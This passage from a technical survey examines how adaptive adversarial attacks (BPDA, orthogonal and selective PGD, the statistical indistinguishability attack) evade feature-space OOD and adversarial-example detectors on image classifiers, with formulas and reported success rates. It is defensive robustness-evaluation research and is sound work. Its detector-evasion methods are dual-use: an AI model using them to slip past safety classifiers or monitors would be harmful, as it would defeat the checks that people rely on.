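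Using the distance to the $k$-th neighbour therefore leaves the gradient intact but creates local minima, where a simple attack can fail even if the detector is not robust. The usual remedies are random restarts, larger early steps or starting near an image that the detector accepts. An attacker could also minimise the average distance to the $k$ nearest features, since replacing one neighbour then changes only one of $k$ terms. Sun and colleagues found that this average detects OOD images about as well as the $k$-th distance, which suggests that lowering one would usually lower the other.

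### Flat ranges and high powers in the Gram score

The Gram score is flat for values inside their recorded ranges. In the earlier example with a range of 2 to 5, the score's slope is 1/5 at a value of 6.5, so the attacker knows to reduce the value, and zero at a value of 4. This doesn't hinder an OOD-to-ID attack, because the attacker wants values inside their ranges. When every value is inside, the gradient is zero and the image has the best possible score.

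Carlini and Wagner deliberately gave their kernel-density penalty a flat region, where the optimiser can reduce the other terms of the loss.

The flat region does hinder an ID-to-OOD attack. The attacker starts with a photograph whose values lie mostly inside their ranges and cannot tell which ones to push out. A simple substitute for the deviation extends the slope inwards, so that a value of 4 counts as (4 − 5)/5 = −0.2 instead of 0. The slope there is then 1/5, and the attacker can push the value upwards until the true deviation starts to grow.

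The predicted class, which selects the ranges, is also a flat step. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label can use that class's ranges from the start, which makes them constants, and add a classification term to secure the label. An attacker who wants an OOD input to pass as in-distribution can target whichever class is easiest.

The high powers cause a different problem. For two channels with activations $a$ and $b$ at a single position, the tenth-order entry is $\left(a^{10}b^{10}\right)^{1/10} = ab$, and its gradient with respect to $a$ is just $b$. Software that follows the formula literally computes

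$$\frac{1}{10}\left(a^{10}b^{10}\right)^{-9/10} \times 10\,a^{9}b^{10}.$$

If both activations are 100, the bracket is $10^{40}$, more than the roughly $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold. The program treats it as infinity, so the first factor becomes zero. The second factor also overflows to infinity, and their product, the computed gradient, is undefined even though the true gradient is 100.

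This overflow begins when both activations reach about 85 at the tenth power, but only when they exceed 7,000 at the fifth. That may be why Liang and colleagues had to stop at the fifth power in their attack. The overflow can be avoided by dividing the products by the largest one before raising them to the power, then multiplying by it after taking the root. Leaving the overflow in place makes the detector harder to test without making it more robust.

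Even with exact arithmetic, a high power concentrates the gradient on the largest product. In the earlier example with products of 2, 4 and 3, the entry at $p = 1$ is equally sensitive to all three. At $p = 10$, its derivative is 0.95 with respect to the 4, 0.07 with respect to the 3 and 0.002 with respect to the 2. An attack that lowers the largest product will soon make another one the largest, so it may need more steps.

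### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

For true flat steps, the standard tool is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. It needs a smooth stand-in that behaves roughly like the step, and works as follows:

1. Pass the image through the whole system, including the true non-differentiable step, and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards from the loss as usual. At the non-differentiable step, use the gradient of the stand-in.
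3. Continue back to the pixels and alter the image as in PGD.
4. Return to step 1 with the altered image.

The stand-in used in the backward pass can be crude because the attack needs only a direction that improves the loss more often than not. Errors in individual steps partly cancel over many iterations, although a crude stand-in means that more iterations are needed. The forward pass uses the true function, so the attacker always knows whether the current image works. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in the forward pass too made the attack many times weaker in one case and useless in another, because the attacker was then optimising against a different system from the real one.

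One example is thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of on/off switches. With ten switches, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Small changes usually flip no switches, so the gradient is zero. The designers' own attack left a CIFAR-10 classifier with 50% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. BPDA, which replaced each switch with a gradual ramp when computing gradients, reduced accuracy to 1% at half that budget and to 0% at the full budget.

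Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at a 2018 conference as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradients that are missing, wrong or too noisy to follow. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

For randomness, they instead averaged the gradient over several runs. Using ten runs per step reduced the accuracy of one randomised defence to 0% at a budget of 0.031. This method is relevant to defences that deliberately add noise, such as ROSS, but not to the three detectors as published.

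BPDA also takes little programming effort. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes an attack library with a ready-made wrapper that runs the true function on the forward pass and a substitute on the backward pass. If the substitute is the identity function, which passes the gradient through unchanged, the attacker needs one line of code.

### A neighbour score that resisted its own gradient

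Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is the closest relative of the nearest-neighbour score in that study. Ma and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to characterise adversarial examples. With $r_i(x)$ for the distance from an image to its $i$-th nearest neighbour in a small batch of clean images,

$$\text{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\big(r_k(x)/r_i(x)\big)}.$$

Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.4, and neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. A high LID means that the neighbours are all about equally far away, which Ma and colleagues found to be typical of adversarial images. Their detector computes LID at every layer and combines the values with logistic regression.

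Ma and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that added local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to the loss, and it never succeeded. Because the attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation, Athalye and colleagues took its total failure as a sign that the optimiser was stuck. They explain that moving towards the current neighbours isn't the same as moving towards the best possible set of neighbours. Their appendix calls the neighbour search non-differentiable in one paragraph and the LID computation differentiable in another. Both descriptions fit a function that has a gradient except where the set of neighbours changes, and that gradient can still mislead the optimiser.

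The attack on LID ignored the detector and used adversarial images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. At a budget of 0.015, about four brightness levels, the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 2%. LID accepted 97% of the attacked images, compared with 98% of clean ones. This is good evidence that a failed gradient attack doesn't imply a robust detector. The attack did not use BPDA, however, so it isn't evidence that surrogate gradients work on neighbour distances. Ma and colleagues had told the attackers that they did not intend LID as a defence.

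The difficulty with LID's gradient may not apply to the $k$-th-neighbour distance. LID depends only on ratios of neighbour distances, so halving an image's distances to all its neighbours leaves LID unchanged but halves the $k$-th distance. An attacker who moves an image towards the training features therefore makes progress against the $k$-th-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues but may make none against LID.

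### Smooth stand-ins for neighbour votes

The most thorough work on surrogate gradients for neighbour methods concerns classifiers. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the most common label among its $k$ nearest training examples. The result of this vote is piecewise constant, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, which makes these classifiers harder to attack with gradients than a distance score.

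An early stand-in replaces the vote with a weighted average in which nearer examples count for more. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, used this kernel substitute:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i = y} e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2/c}}{\sum_{i} e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2/c}}$$

With $c = 0.1$ and the distances from the earlier example (0.28, 0.63 and 0.89), the nearest neighbour has 96% of the weight. The average therefore behaves much like a single-neighbour vote, but it has a gradient. Its denominator has the same form as the kernel density that Carlini and Wagner attacked.

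Wang and colleagues used FGSM on the substitute to attack single-neighbour classifiers for three small datasets, including handwritten 1s and 7s. The attack was weaker than moving each input in a straight line toward the nearest example with a different label. That isn't surprising, since it took only one step and used the substitute for both the forward and backward passes, which Athalye and colleagues warn against. The classifiers also worked on raw inputs, which an attacker can move along that line directly. Against a detector that works in feature space, the attacker can't move the features directly and needs a gradient through the backbone.

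Deep k-nearest neighbours (Papernot and McDaniel, *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, 2018) takes the vote in feature space. It finds an image's 75 nearest training images at each layer of a network and adds up their labels. It also gives the image a credibility, the share of held-out images whose neighbours agree less than its own do. The paper concludes that low credibility flags both adversarial and OOD images.

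Papernot and McDaniel tried an adaptive attack too. It altered an image until its first-layer features matched those of one training image from another class. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, point out that this demands more than necessary, because the attacker needs only a majority of neighbours from the wrong class. They chose $m$ training images $x_i$ of a wrong class and minimised a smooth count of those still outside the neighbourhood,

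$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\ell} \sigma\big(\|f_\ell(x_i) - f_\ell(x+\delta)\|_2 - \eta_\ell\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4u}},$$

where $f_\ell$ gives the features at layer $\ell$ and $\eta_\ell$ is the typical distance to the $k$-th neighbour there. Suppose $\eta_\ell = 0.5$. The true rule gives a training image no vote at a distance of 0.7 or at 0.6, so moving closer appears to achieve nothing. The smooth count falls from 0.69 to 0.60, which tells the attacker to continue.

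They tested the attack on MNIST, where deep k-nearest neighbours classified 98.83% of clean digits correctly.

| Limit on the attack | Accuracy under the original adaptive attack (%) | Accuracy under the smooth count (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No pixel value changes by more than 0.2 | 88.91 | 17.44 |
| L2 length of about 3.5 | 50.04 | 0.59 |
| L2 length penalised but not fixed | 16.02 (mean length 3.46) | 0.00 (mean length 2.16) |

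The first row alone reverses the conclusion about the defence. A budget of 0.2 is far larger than 8/255, though MNIST digits remain legible at that level. Sitawarin and Wagner also kept the chosen training images and the distances $\eta_\ell$ fixed throughout, although the true neighbours change as the attack changes the image.

Sitawarin and Wagner corrected this the following year in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020), where they recompute both about every 20 steps. They also replace the sigmoid, which is nearly flat for distant images, with a ReLU, which keeps its slope however distant the image is and drops to zero once a training image is near enough. Some runs start from nearby images of other classes, which helps with local minima like the one in the angle example.

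The new attack fooled every model on all 100 test digits. The table gives the mean L2 size of the perturbation it needed, so larger numbers mean a more robust model. The figures for the networks alone come from the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Model | Normal backbone, 2019 attack | Normal backbone, 2020 attack | Adversarially trained backbone, 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without neighbours | – | 1.40 | 2.83 |
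| Deep k-nearest neighbours | 1.99 | 1.75 | 2.46 |
| Neighbours at the penultimate layer only | 2.10 (94% success) | 1.52 | 2.30 |
| Neighbours on pooled features (Dubey and colleagues) | 2.01 | 1.26 | 2.40 |

Under the older attack, fooling any of the three neighbour methods appeared to require perturbations at least 40% larger than fooling the plain network. With the better attack, the advantage shrank to 25% for deep k-nearest neighbours and 9% for the single-layer version, and disappeared for the third method. Sitawarin and Wagner had themselves proposed the single-layer version in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019). Adversarial training of the backbone helped much more than any neighbour search.

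The results for credibility matter more here because it is the part that works as a detector, and they are more favourable to the defender. The 2020 attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the resulting digits have very low credibility. When Sitawarin and Wagner also required about 98% of the neighbours to come from the wrong class, the mean perturbation rose from 1.75 to 3.39, and it reached 4.03 when they required all of them to. People can see changes of this size, and the digits begin to look like the wrong class. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore think credibility may be a good filter on MNIST, though a better attack could prove them wrong.

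An operator would still have to choose a threshold. In the 2019 experiments, rejecting digits with a credibility below 0.1 reduced accuracy on clean digits to 91.15%. At a budget of 0.2, 28% of the attacked digits still passed, even though the attack wasn't designed to raise credibility.

The AdvKNN attack of Li and colleagues trains a small neural network to imitate the proportions of labels among the neighbours, then attacks that network. On MNIST it reduced the accuracy of deep k-nearest neighbours to 5.97%. Ordinary BIM against the classifier reduced it to 16.80%, so most of the drop did not require the imitation network. On a dataset of clothing images, BIM was slightly more effective than AdvKNN against a single-layer neighbour classifier, reducing accuracy to 5.82% compared with 7.54%. The neighbours depend on the same features as the classifier, so an attack that pushes those features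 into another class usually changes the neighbours too.

### The detector of Cohen and colleagues

The main opposing result comes from *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019). Its detector compares the test image's nearest training images in feature space with the training images that most helped the network reach its prediction. It finds the helpful images with influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affects the loss on the test image. The two sets largely coincide for a normal image but tend to differ for an adversarial one. The detector feeds each helpful image's distance from the test image and its rank among the neighbours into a logistic regression.

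For the white-box test they added a term to the Carlini–Wagner loss:

$$\|x - x'\|_2^2 + c\left(\ell_{\text{CW}}(x') + \sum_{i=1}^{M}\|f(x') - f(h_i)\|_1\right)$$

Here $\ell_{\text{CW}}$ pushes the image towards a wrong label, and $h_1, \dots, h_M$ are the training images that most helped the network classify the original image. Cohen and colleagues write that ideally the attack would have targeted the neighbours of the altered image, but "differentiating over the nearest neighbor algorithm is not feasible". On 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attack lowered the detector's accuracy from 91.95% to 90.81%, and they concluded that the detector is robust in a white-box setting.

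This test was probably weak, mainly because the two terms in the bracket work against each other. The images that helped the network recognise a cat are presumably mostly cats, so the added term pulls the features back towards cats while the other term pushes them towards a different class. The result is probably a point just across the boundary, close to neither class. But the detector looks up the images that helped the prediction it is given, and after a successful attack that prediction is wrong. To evade the detector, the altered image should be close to helpful images for the wrong class.

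The attack also multiplies both terms by a single constant $c$, so the attacker can't adjust the balance between changing the label and evading the detector. The evasion term sums absolute differences over every feature and all $M$ helpful images, so it could easily dominate the label term. Borji's attack on the Mahalanobis score also began to fail once the distance term had too much weight.

The results also suggest that the attack was weak. It did more harm to a detector based on deep k-nearest neighbours (93.45% to 90.99%) than to its target, and it made the Mahalanobis detector more accurate (90.70% to 92.29%). Cohen and colleagues attribute this gain to the Mahalanobis detector ignoring local structure, but it would also fit an attack that left the features in an unusual part of feature space. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed limit on the perturbation, so the target's loss of one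 point more likely reflects a poor search than a lack of images that could evade the detector.

The claim about differentiation is true of the ranks, which change only in jumps, but the detector works almost as well without them. In Cohen and colleagues' test against DeepFool, the distances to the helpful images alone gave an AUROC of 99.79%, compared with 99.82% for all the measurements together. They also suggest that an operator could simply threshold those distances. Each distance has an ordinary gradient once the helpful images are fixed, and an attacker could update the list of images every few steps, as Sitawarin and Wagner do with their training images.

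Updating the list would be slow, because the influence calculation runs through the training set for every new image. Cohen and colleagues used a random 10,000 of their 49,000 training images to save time. The calculation would slow an attack, but Athalye and colleagues argue that this doesn't make a defence more robust.

No later attack on this detector seems to have been published, so its robustness remains untested. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) still lists it among state-of-the-art detectors. The same list includes LID, although Athalye and colleagues had shown five years earlier that LID accepts high-confidence adversarial images.

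### How far the analogy reaches

There appears to be no published surrogate-gradient attack on the $k$-th-neighbour OOD score of Sun and colleagues, so the evidence about it comes from similar methods. The deep k-nearest neighbours classifier is fairly similar, because both methods measure distances between features scaled to length one. The OOD score should be easier to attack in one respect, since it uses a distance where the classifier uses votes. An attacker trying to make an OOD input look in-distribution also doesn't need its neighbours to belong to a particular class.

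Other differences limit the comparison. The strongest results against deep k-nearest neighbours come from MNIST, a small network and perturbations that would be large for colour photographs. The attacks also aimed mainly to change the predicted label. When Sitawarin and Wagner also required the neighbours to agree, the perturbation needed roughly doubled. Nobody has measured the corresponding increase for the OOD score on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

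An attacker can also avoid the neighbour search by matching the features of a single ID image, as Liang and colleagues did. The loss for that attack is smooth and involves no sorting, search index or vote. The remaining obstacle is the backbone, whose features may not be able to move far enough within the budget.

There is more direct evidence for the Gram score, which Liang and colleagues attacked, but their attack started from random noise, allowed large changes and used only the first five powers. Applying their result to all ten powers, or to photographs changed by at most 8/255, again relies on analogy. Judging by the arithmetic, including the other five powers in the attack seems to be a programming problem. It is harder to predict whether an attacker can bring every layer's correlations into range with a small perturbation, because copying the penultimate features does not guarantee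 this.

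## Whether checking several layers raises the attacker's cost

The Gram detector reads every layer, and the full Mahalanobis detector adds up scores from several. The argument for doing this is that an attacked image then has to look normal at every layer and still produce the output the attacker wants. With a target label $t$ and checks at $m$ layers, the successful perturbations are

$$A = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,\;\; x+\delta \text{ gets label } t,\;\; S_\ell(x+\delta) \ge \tau_\ell \text{ for } \ell = 1,\dots,m\}.$$

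With the other thresholds fixed, adding a check can only remove perturbations from this set. But the attacker needs just one, so the check helps only if it removes all those within the attacker's budget.

Take an image with two pixels whose label changes once $\delta_1 + \delta_2 \ge 1$. The cheapest attack moves each pixel by 0.5.

- Check A accepts the image if the two changes differ by at most 0.2. The attack (0.5, 0.5) passes, so the check costs the attacker nothing.
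- Check B accepts the image if $\delta_1 \le 0.2$. The other pixel then has to move by 0.8, so the necessary budget rises from 0.5 to 0.8.
- With both checks, $\delta_1$ can be at most 0.2 and $\delta_2$ at most 0.4. Their sum never reaches 1, so no attack works.

Checking several layers therefore stops an attacker only when no perturbation within the budget can pass every check and produce the required label. If the budget is unlimited, extra layers can't stop the attacker; they only increase the size of the perturbation needed.

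If the operator keeps the overall false-alarm rate fixed, adding checks makes the existing ones more lenient. With ten independent checks and 5% false alarms overall, each check can reject only about 0.5% of clean images. A detector that sums scores across layers has a similar weakness, because a very typical score at one layer can offset an abnormal score at another.

Earlier tests of multi-layer checks gave mixed results. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector caught garbage images that Lee and colleagues had optimised against only one layer, but Borji's attack evaded checks at two layers once his loss included both. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) studied three defences that combine weaker ones, and an adaptive attacker beat all three with low distortion.

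### Opposed gradients and wasted perturbation

With a target label, the joint objective takes the form

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L_t(x+\delta) + \lambda\, g(x+\delta),$$

where $L_t$ is the classification loss for the target label and $g$ is the detector's alarm. Suppose that at some step the gradients with respect to two pixels are $\nabla L_t = (3, 1)$ and $\nabla g = (-2, 1)$. The table shows how a small step against the combined gradient changes each term, per unit of step size.

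| Weight $\lambda$ | Combined gradient | Change in $L_t$ | Change in $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (2.8, 1.1) | −9.5 | +4.5 |
| 1.5 | (0, 2.5) | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | (−3, 4) | +5 | −10 |

Only weights between 1 and 2 lower both terms. With a smaller weight, the attack produces the target label but triggers the detector, and with a larger one it evades the detector but misses the target label. The attack fails in both cases, which makes the detector look robust.

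Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call it "perturbation waste" when the attack uses its perturbation budget on a goal it has already met while the other remains unmet. They also note that the right range for $\lambda$ can change during the search, so in the worst case no fixed value works throughout.

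They propose two remedies. Selective descent drops $\lambda$ and works on one goal at a time. It lowers $L_t$ until the image has the target label, then lowers $g$, and returns to $L_t$ if the label is lost. Orthogonal descent takes turns in the same way but first removes from each gradient the part that would affect the other goal:

$$u = \begin{cases} \nabla L_t - \dfrac{\nabla L_t \cdot \nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g & \text{if the label is not yet } t,\\[2ex] \nabla g - \dfrac{\nabla g \cdot \nabla L_t}{\|\nabla L_t\|^2}\,\nabla L_t & \text{if it is.}\end{cases}$$

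In the example, the classifier's turn gives $u = (1, 2)$. To a first approximation, a step against $u$ lowers $L_t$ by 5 and leaves $g$ unchanged. This $u$ is the combined gradient for $\lambda = 1$, and the detector's turn gives the one for $\lambda = 2$, so the method in effect recomputes both ends of the workable range of $\lambda$ at every step. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, $u$ is zero, and no small step from that point can help one goal without harming the other.

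Bryniarski and colleagues tested the attacks on four published detectors, three on CIFAR-10 and the steganalysis detector on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of attacks that both made the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label and evaded the detector, with the detector's threshold set for 5% false alarms.

| Detector | What it checks | Success first reported | Orthogonal / selective, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | Orthogonal / selective, $\epsilon = 0.031$ |
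|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Similarity of activations to a planted pattern's signature | 2 | 100 / 99.8 | 100 / 99.6 |
| Dense layer analysis | Activations of the dense layers | at most 13 | 37.4 / 83.0 | 100 / 100 |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | Disagreement with a second, transformed network | at most 9 | 93.1 / 91.1 | 100 / 100 |
| Steganalysis | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3 | 98.8 / – | 100 / – |

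The tested version of the steganalysis detector used a small neural network instead of the original final classifier, so the result applies more to the pixel statistics than to the exact published system.

Dense layer analysis is the closest of the four to a feature-space OOD detector. Against it, the orthogonal attack did much worse than the selective one at the smaller perturbation budget. Someone who had tried only the orthogonal attack would have concluded that the detector stops most attacks. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method blindly.

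Later work has taken up this kind of test. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes orthogonal descent and a method for training a detector on attacked images. *GraphRectify* (2026) presents a detector and uses joint attacks on the classifier and detector in its final evaluation.

### The statistical indistinguishability attack

Bryniarski and colleagues change how an attack balances its goals. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) instead makes the attack's detector term independent of any particular detector. Its statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA) alters a batch of images together until their features at every layer follow the same distribution as those of natural images.

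To compare two sets of images at layer $\ell$, SIA uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity between pairs of images,

$$k_\ell(x, z) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(z)\|^2}{2\sigma_\ell^2}\right),$$

and compares the average similarity within each set to the average similarity between the sets. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the MMD is close to zero.

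Matching a distribution is a stricter requirement than making every image look typical. Suppose a feature is −1 on half of the clean images and 1 on the other half. An attack that minimises the distance to the mean would bring the feature to 0 on every image. A detector based on that distance would accept each image, but the MMD between the attacked batch and the clean data would be large because no clean image has a value of 0.

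For starting images $X_0 = \{x_1, x_2, \dots\}$ with perturbations $\Delta = \{\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots\}$ and target labels $t_j$, the full objective is

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{N} \gamma_\ell\, \text{MMD}_\ell(X_g,\, X_0 + \Delta) \;+\; \sum_j L_{t_j}(x_j + \delta_j).$$

The guide set $X_g$ contains natural images that the classifier already assigns the target labels. Both goals therefore pull the features towards the same class, unlike in Cohen and colleagues' attack. Kaya and colleagues give every layer the same weight $\gamma$, average over three guide sets to avoid overfitting, and run 200 steps of PGD on 250 images at a time. Their usual budget is 0.03, just under 8/255.

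The first attack targeted a single layer of a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The detectors classify a whole set of images as adversarial or not, which gives them much more evidence than one image would. Attacking the penultimate layer reduced detection there to 1% of sets of 100 images, but detectors at earlier layers, up to about the 14th of the 17 layers, still caught between 80% and 100% of the sets. Attacking the 5th layer reduced detection there to 3%, but detection at the 14th layer remained at 100%.

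The reason seems to be that images similar at one layer need not be similar at another. At several layers, Kaya and colleagues ranked photographs of horses by their distance from a photograph of a ship. The average rank correlation was 0.77 between layers 2 and 5 but only 0.16 between layers 2 and 14.

This also explains why an older attack fails, since it picks one natural photograph for each image and copies that photograph's features. Even when it targeted all layers, detectors still caught 78% of the sets on average, and 100% at the best layer. SIA doesn't have to match a single photograph. In one example, it altered an image of a candle so that it was classified as a bow tie, and the nearest natural image to the result was an orange at layer 7, a lampshade at layer 12 and a bow tie at layer 17.

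When the attack's loss included all layers, 97% of the altered images got their target label, and detection at each layer caught between 0% and 3% of sets of 100 images. The attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time across three network types on CIFAR-10, and 100% of the time on Tiny ImageNet. The match is imperfect, since a detector that could train on 1,000 attacked images and test on another 1,000 still caught 78% of the sets.

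The goals of getting the target label and evading detection conflict mildly as the weight $\gamma$ increases. At $\gamma = 1$, every image got its target label, but the penultimate-layer detector caught 20% of sets of 300. At $\gamma = 32$, 97% of the images got their target label and the detector caught 6% of the sets. At $\gamma = 128$, detection fell to 0.3% but only 58% of the images got their target label, so an attacker who tried only this largest weight would have overestimated the conflict.

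Kaya and colleagues then used the same images against four detectors that examine one image at a time. The scores below are areas under the detection curve for false-alarm rates up to 20%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Layers | Plain PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Penultimate | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| I-Defender (a Gaussian mixture per class) | Penultimate | 0.77 | 0.61 |
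| The odds are odd (change of logits under noise) | Logits | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| JTLA (labels of nearest neighbours) | All | 0.62 | 0.60 |

JTLA, from *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020), tests at each layer whether the labels of an image's nearest neighbours have their usual proportions, then converts the results to p-values and combines them. Although it uses every layer, it did no better under SIA than the best single-layer detectors. It was already weak against plain PGD, so SIA could lower its performance only a little further. These results are poor evidence either that checking many layers helps or that SIA defeated an otherwise good multi-layer detector.

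The remaining tests involved changes of dataset. Two detectors recognised a switch from Boeing 737s to 747s and the addition of snow to photographs in every trial with 100 images, but after the attack they recognised neither change, even with 300. The OOD detector was ReAct, which caps the penultimate activations before computing the energy score. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, it wrongly accepted 19% of house-number images before the attack and 95% after SIA had altered them by at most 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels. ReAct doesn't check several layers, so SIA has not been tested on a multi-layer OOD detector.

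### Whether more layers force larger perturbations

Even if all these detectors fail, checking more layers might still force the attacker to change the image more. The cleanest test would keep the backbone and false-alarm rate fixed and measure the smallest successful perturbation as the number of layers grows, but no one seems to have run it.

*Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to testing whether checking several layers makes attacks harder. Its detector trains a classifier on each of three layers, combines the outputs, and rejects an image if no class scores high enough. The paper compares this detector with a version that reads only the last layer, using an adaptive attack with perturbations of equal L2 size and setting both versions to reject 10% of clean images. The three-layer version did slightly better on MNIST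 and CIFAR-10.

That small advantage may disappear under a better attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) re-examined the three-layer detector on 100 images and found that the original attack had not converged on any of them. Repairing the attack reduced the share of images that withstood it from 75% to 3%. The paper did not re-examine the last-layer version, so the effect of the two extra layers under a working attack is unknown.

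Comparing different detectors at about the same perturbation budget, 8/255, also doesn't show whether checking several layers makes attacks harder. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) evaluates the logit-based odds test against an attack that imitates the logits of natural images.

| Detector | Layers | Attacked images that evade it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Odds test | Logits | 99.1 |
| Honeypot | One | 100 |
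| Dense layer analysis | Dense layers | 100 |
| Deep neural rejection | Three | 97 |

Every detector fails almost completely at this budget, so the table can't show whether some need a larger perturbation than others. The differences should appear at smaller budgets. At 0.01, the better of Bryniarski and colleagues' attacks beat the honeypot every time and dense layer analysis 83% of the time, but the two detectors differ in far more than the number of layers they check.

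The odds test also shows that SIA isn't always the strongest attack. The test still scored 0.65 against SIA, well above chance, while the attack designed for the test evaded detection almost completely. The multi-layer results for SIA may likewise understate what a tailored attack could do.

Kaya and colleagues' results don't rule out that checking several layers makes attacks moderately harder. On their CIFAR-10 network, a strong attack on the classifier alone succeeded on 99% of images at a budget of 0.01. They ran SIA at 0.03 and don't report whether 0.01 would also have been enough to evade every layer. On an adversarially trained network, PGD and SIA both succeeded on 42% of images at 0.03, so matching the features didn't lower the success rate. But the penultimate-layer detector still caught 37% of SIA's 300-image sets at that budget, and 46% at 0.07.

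Checking extra layers seems more useful against an attacker who lacks the network's weights. When Kaya and colleagues made the attack images on one ResNet and sent them to another, only 46% of the attacks worked. The best layer's detector caught 84% of sets of 100 images, compared with 3% when the attacker had the weights. The average layer's detector caught only 20%, so a defender who relied on one layer could easily have chosen a poor one.

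A detector also has to combine its layers well. In *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina fitted multi-layer Mahalanobis and LID detectors on a small set of clean images, without attacked examples to set the layer weights. The detectors' AUROCs ranged from 30% to 79%, even though the attacks were not designed to evade them.

The only direct comparison for the Gram detector comes from Liang and colleagues. Their attacks reduced the Gram and multi-layer Mahalanobis detectors to chance at an L2 limit that was also enough to defeat ODIN, which uses only the logits. The attacks on Gram and ODIN both used 100 steps, so checking every layer didn't noticeably slow the attack. But because every detector failed at that limit, the result can't show which one takes the largest perturbation to defeat.

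Liang and colleagues also argue that an attacker can easily match what the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector measures, because it reduces each channel to an average. This argument is weaker for Gram matrices, because a single layer with 512 channels gives 5,120 row sums over ten powers, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values to adjust. But the count doesn't show that an attack is impossible, since the sums only have to fall within ranges and the ten sums for a channel probably move together.

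Work in other settings suggests that trying to evade a detector can weaken an attack. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) uses Gram matrices to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. When the attacker trained the network to give triggered and clean images similar Gram matrices, both the accuracy on clean images and the success rate of the trigger fell significantly. However, that attacker changes the network as well as the image. In *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026), which studies networks that classify graph data, trying to evade the detector cut the attack's success on one model from 37% to 1%, and the detector's AUROC stayed at 74%.

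Nobody appears to have measured the smallest perturbation that both causes a wrong label and evades the published Gram detector. An attack that makes an out-of-distribution input look in-distribution would need a separate measurement, because the attacker doesn't have to cause a wrong label and faces only the possible conflict between layers.

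## How feature-space and logit-based scores compare under equal attack

Lorenz and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance easily beats the softmax and energy scores when an attack targets only the classifier. Borji saw the same gap on a CIFAR-10 network, where the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98% of ordinary PGD images and the softmax detector flagged none. Under his own attack, the gap vanished once the loss included the Mahalanobis distance. A comparison of scores is therefore of little use unless each score faces an attack equally well designed to defeat it.

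### What an equal attack requires

Comparing scores under equal attack requires the same backbone, dataset and perturbation budget for each one. Changing the backbone alone can reorder the detectors, even on clean images. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained for robustness. With the robust network, the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis score fell from 87.88% to 74.92%, while the softmax score rose from 89.83% to 91.63% and nearest neighbours from 92.19% to 93.27%.

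Each score also needs an attack designed for it, because an attack aimed at something else gives only a lower bound on the damage possible. The tests should include attacks on both ID and OOD images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, showed that small changes to either kind of image fool common detectors, but a defence can still withstand only one of the two attacks. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, tested ATOM, which trains a network on attacked OOD images. With photographs of textures as the OOD set, they measured an AUROC of 76.81% when they attacked the OOD images and 11.40% when they attacked the ID images.

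Any threshold should come from clean images that the detector was not fitted on. Borji's detector with a separate covariance for each class seemed to catch every attack only because its threshold rejected most new images.

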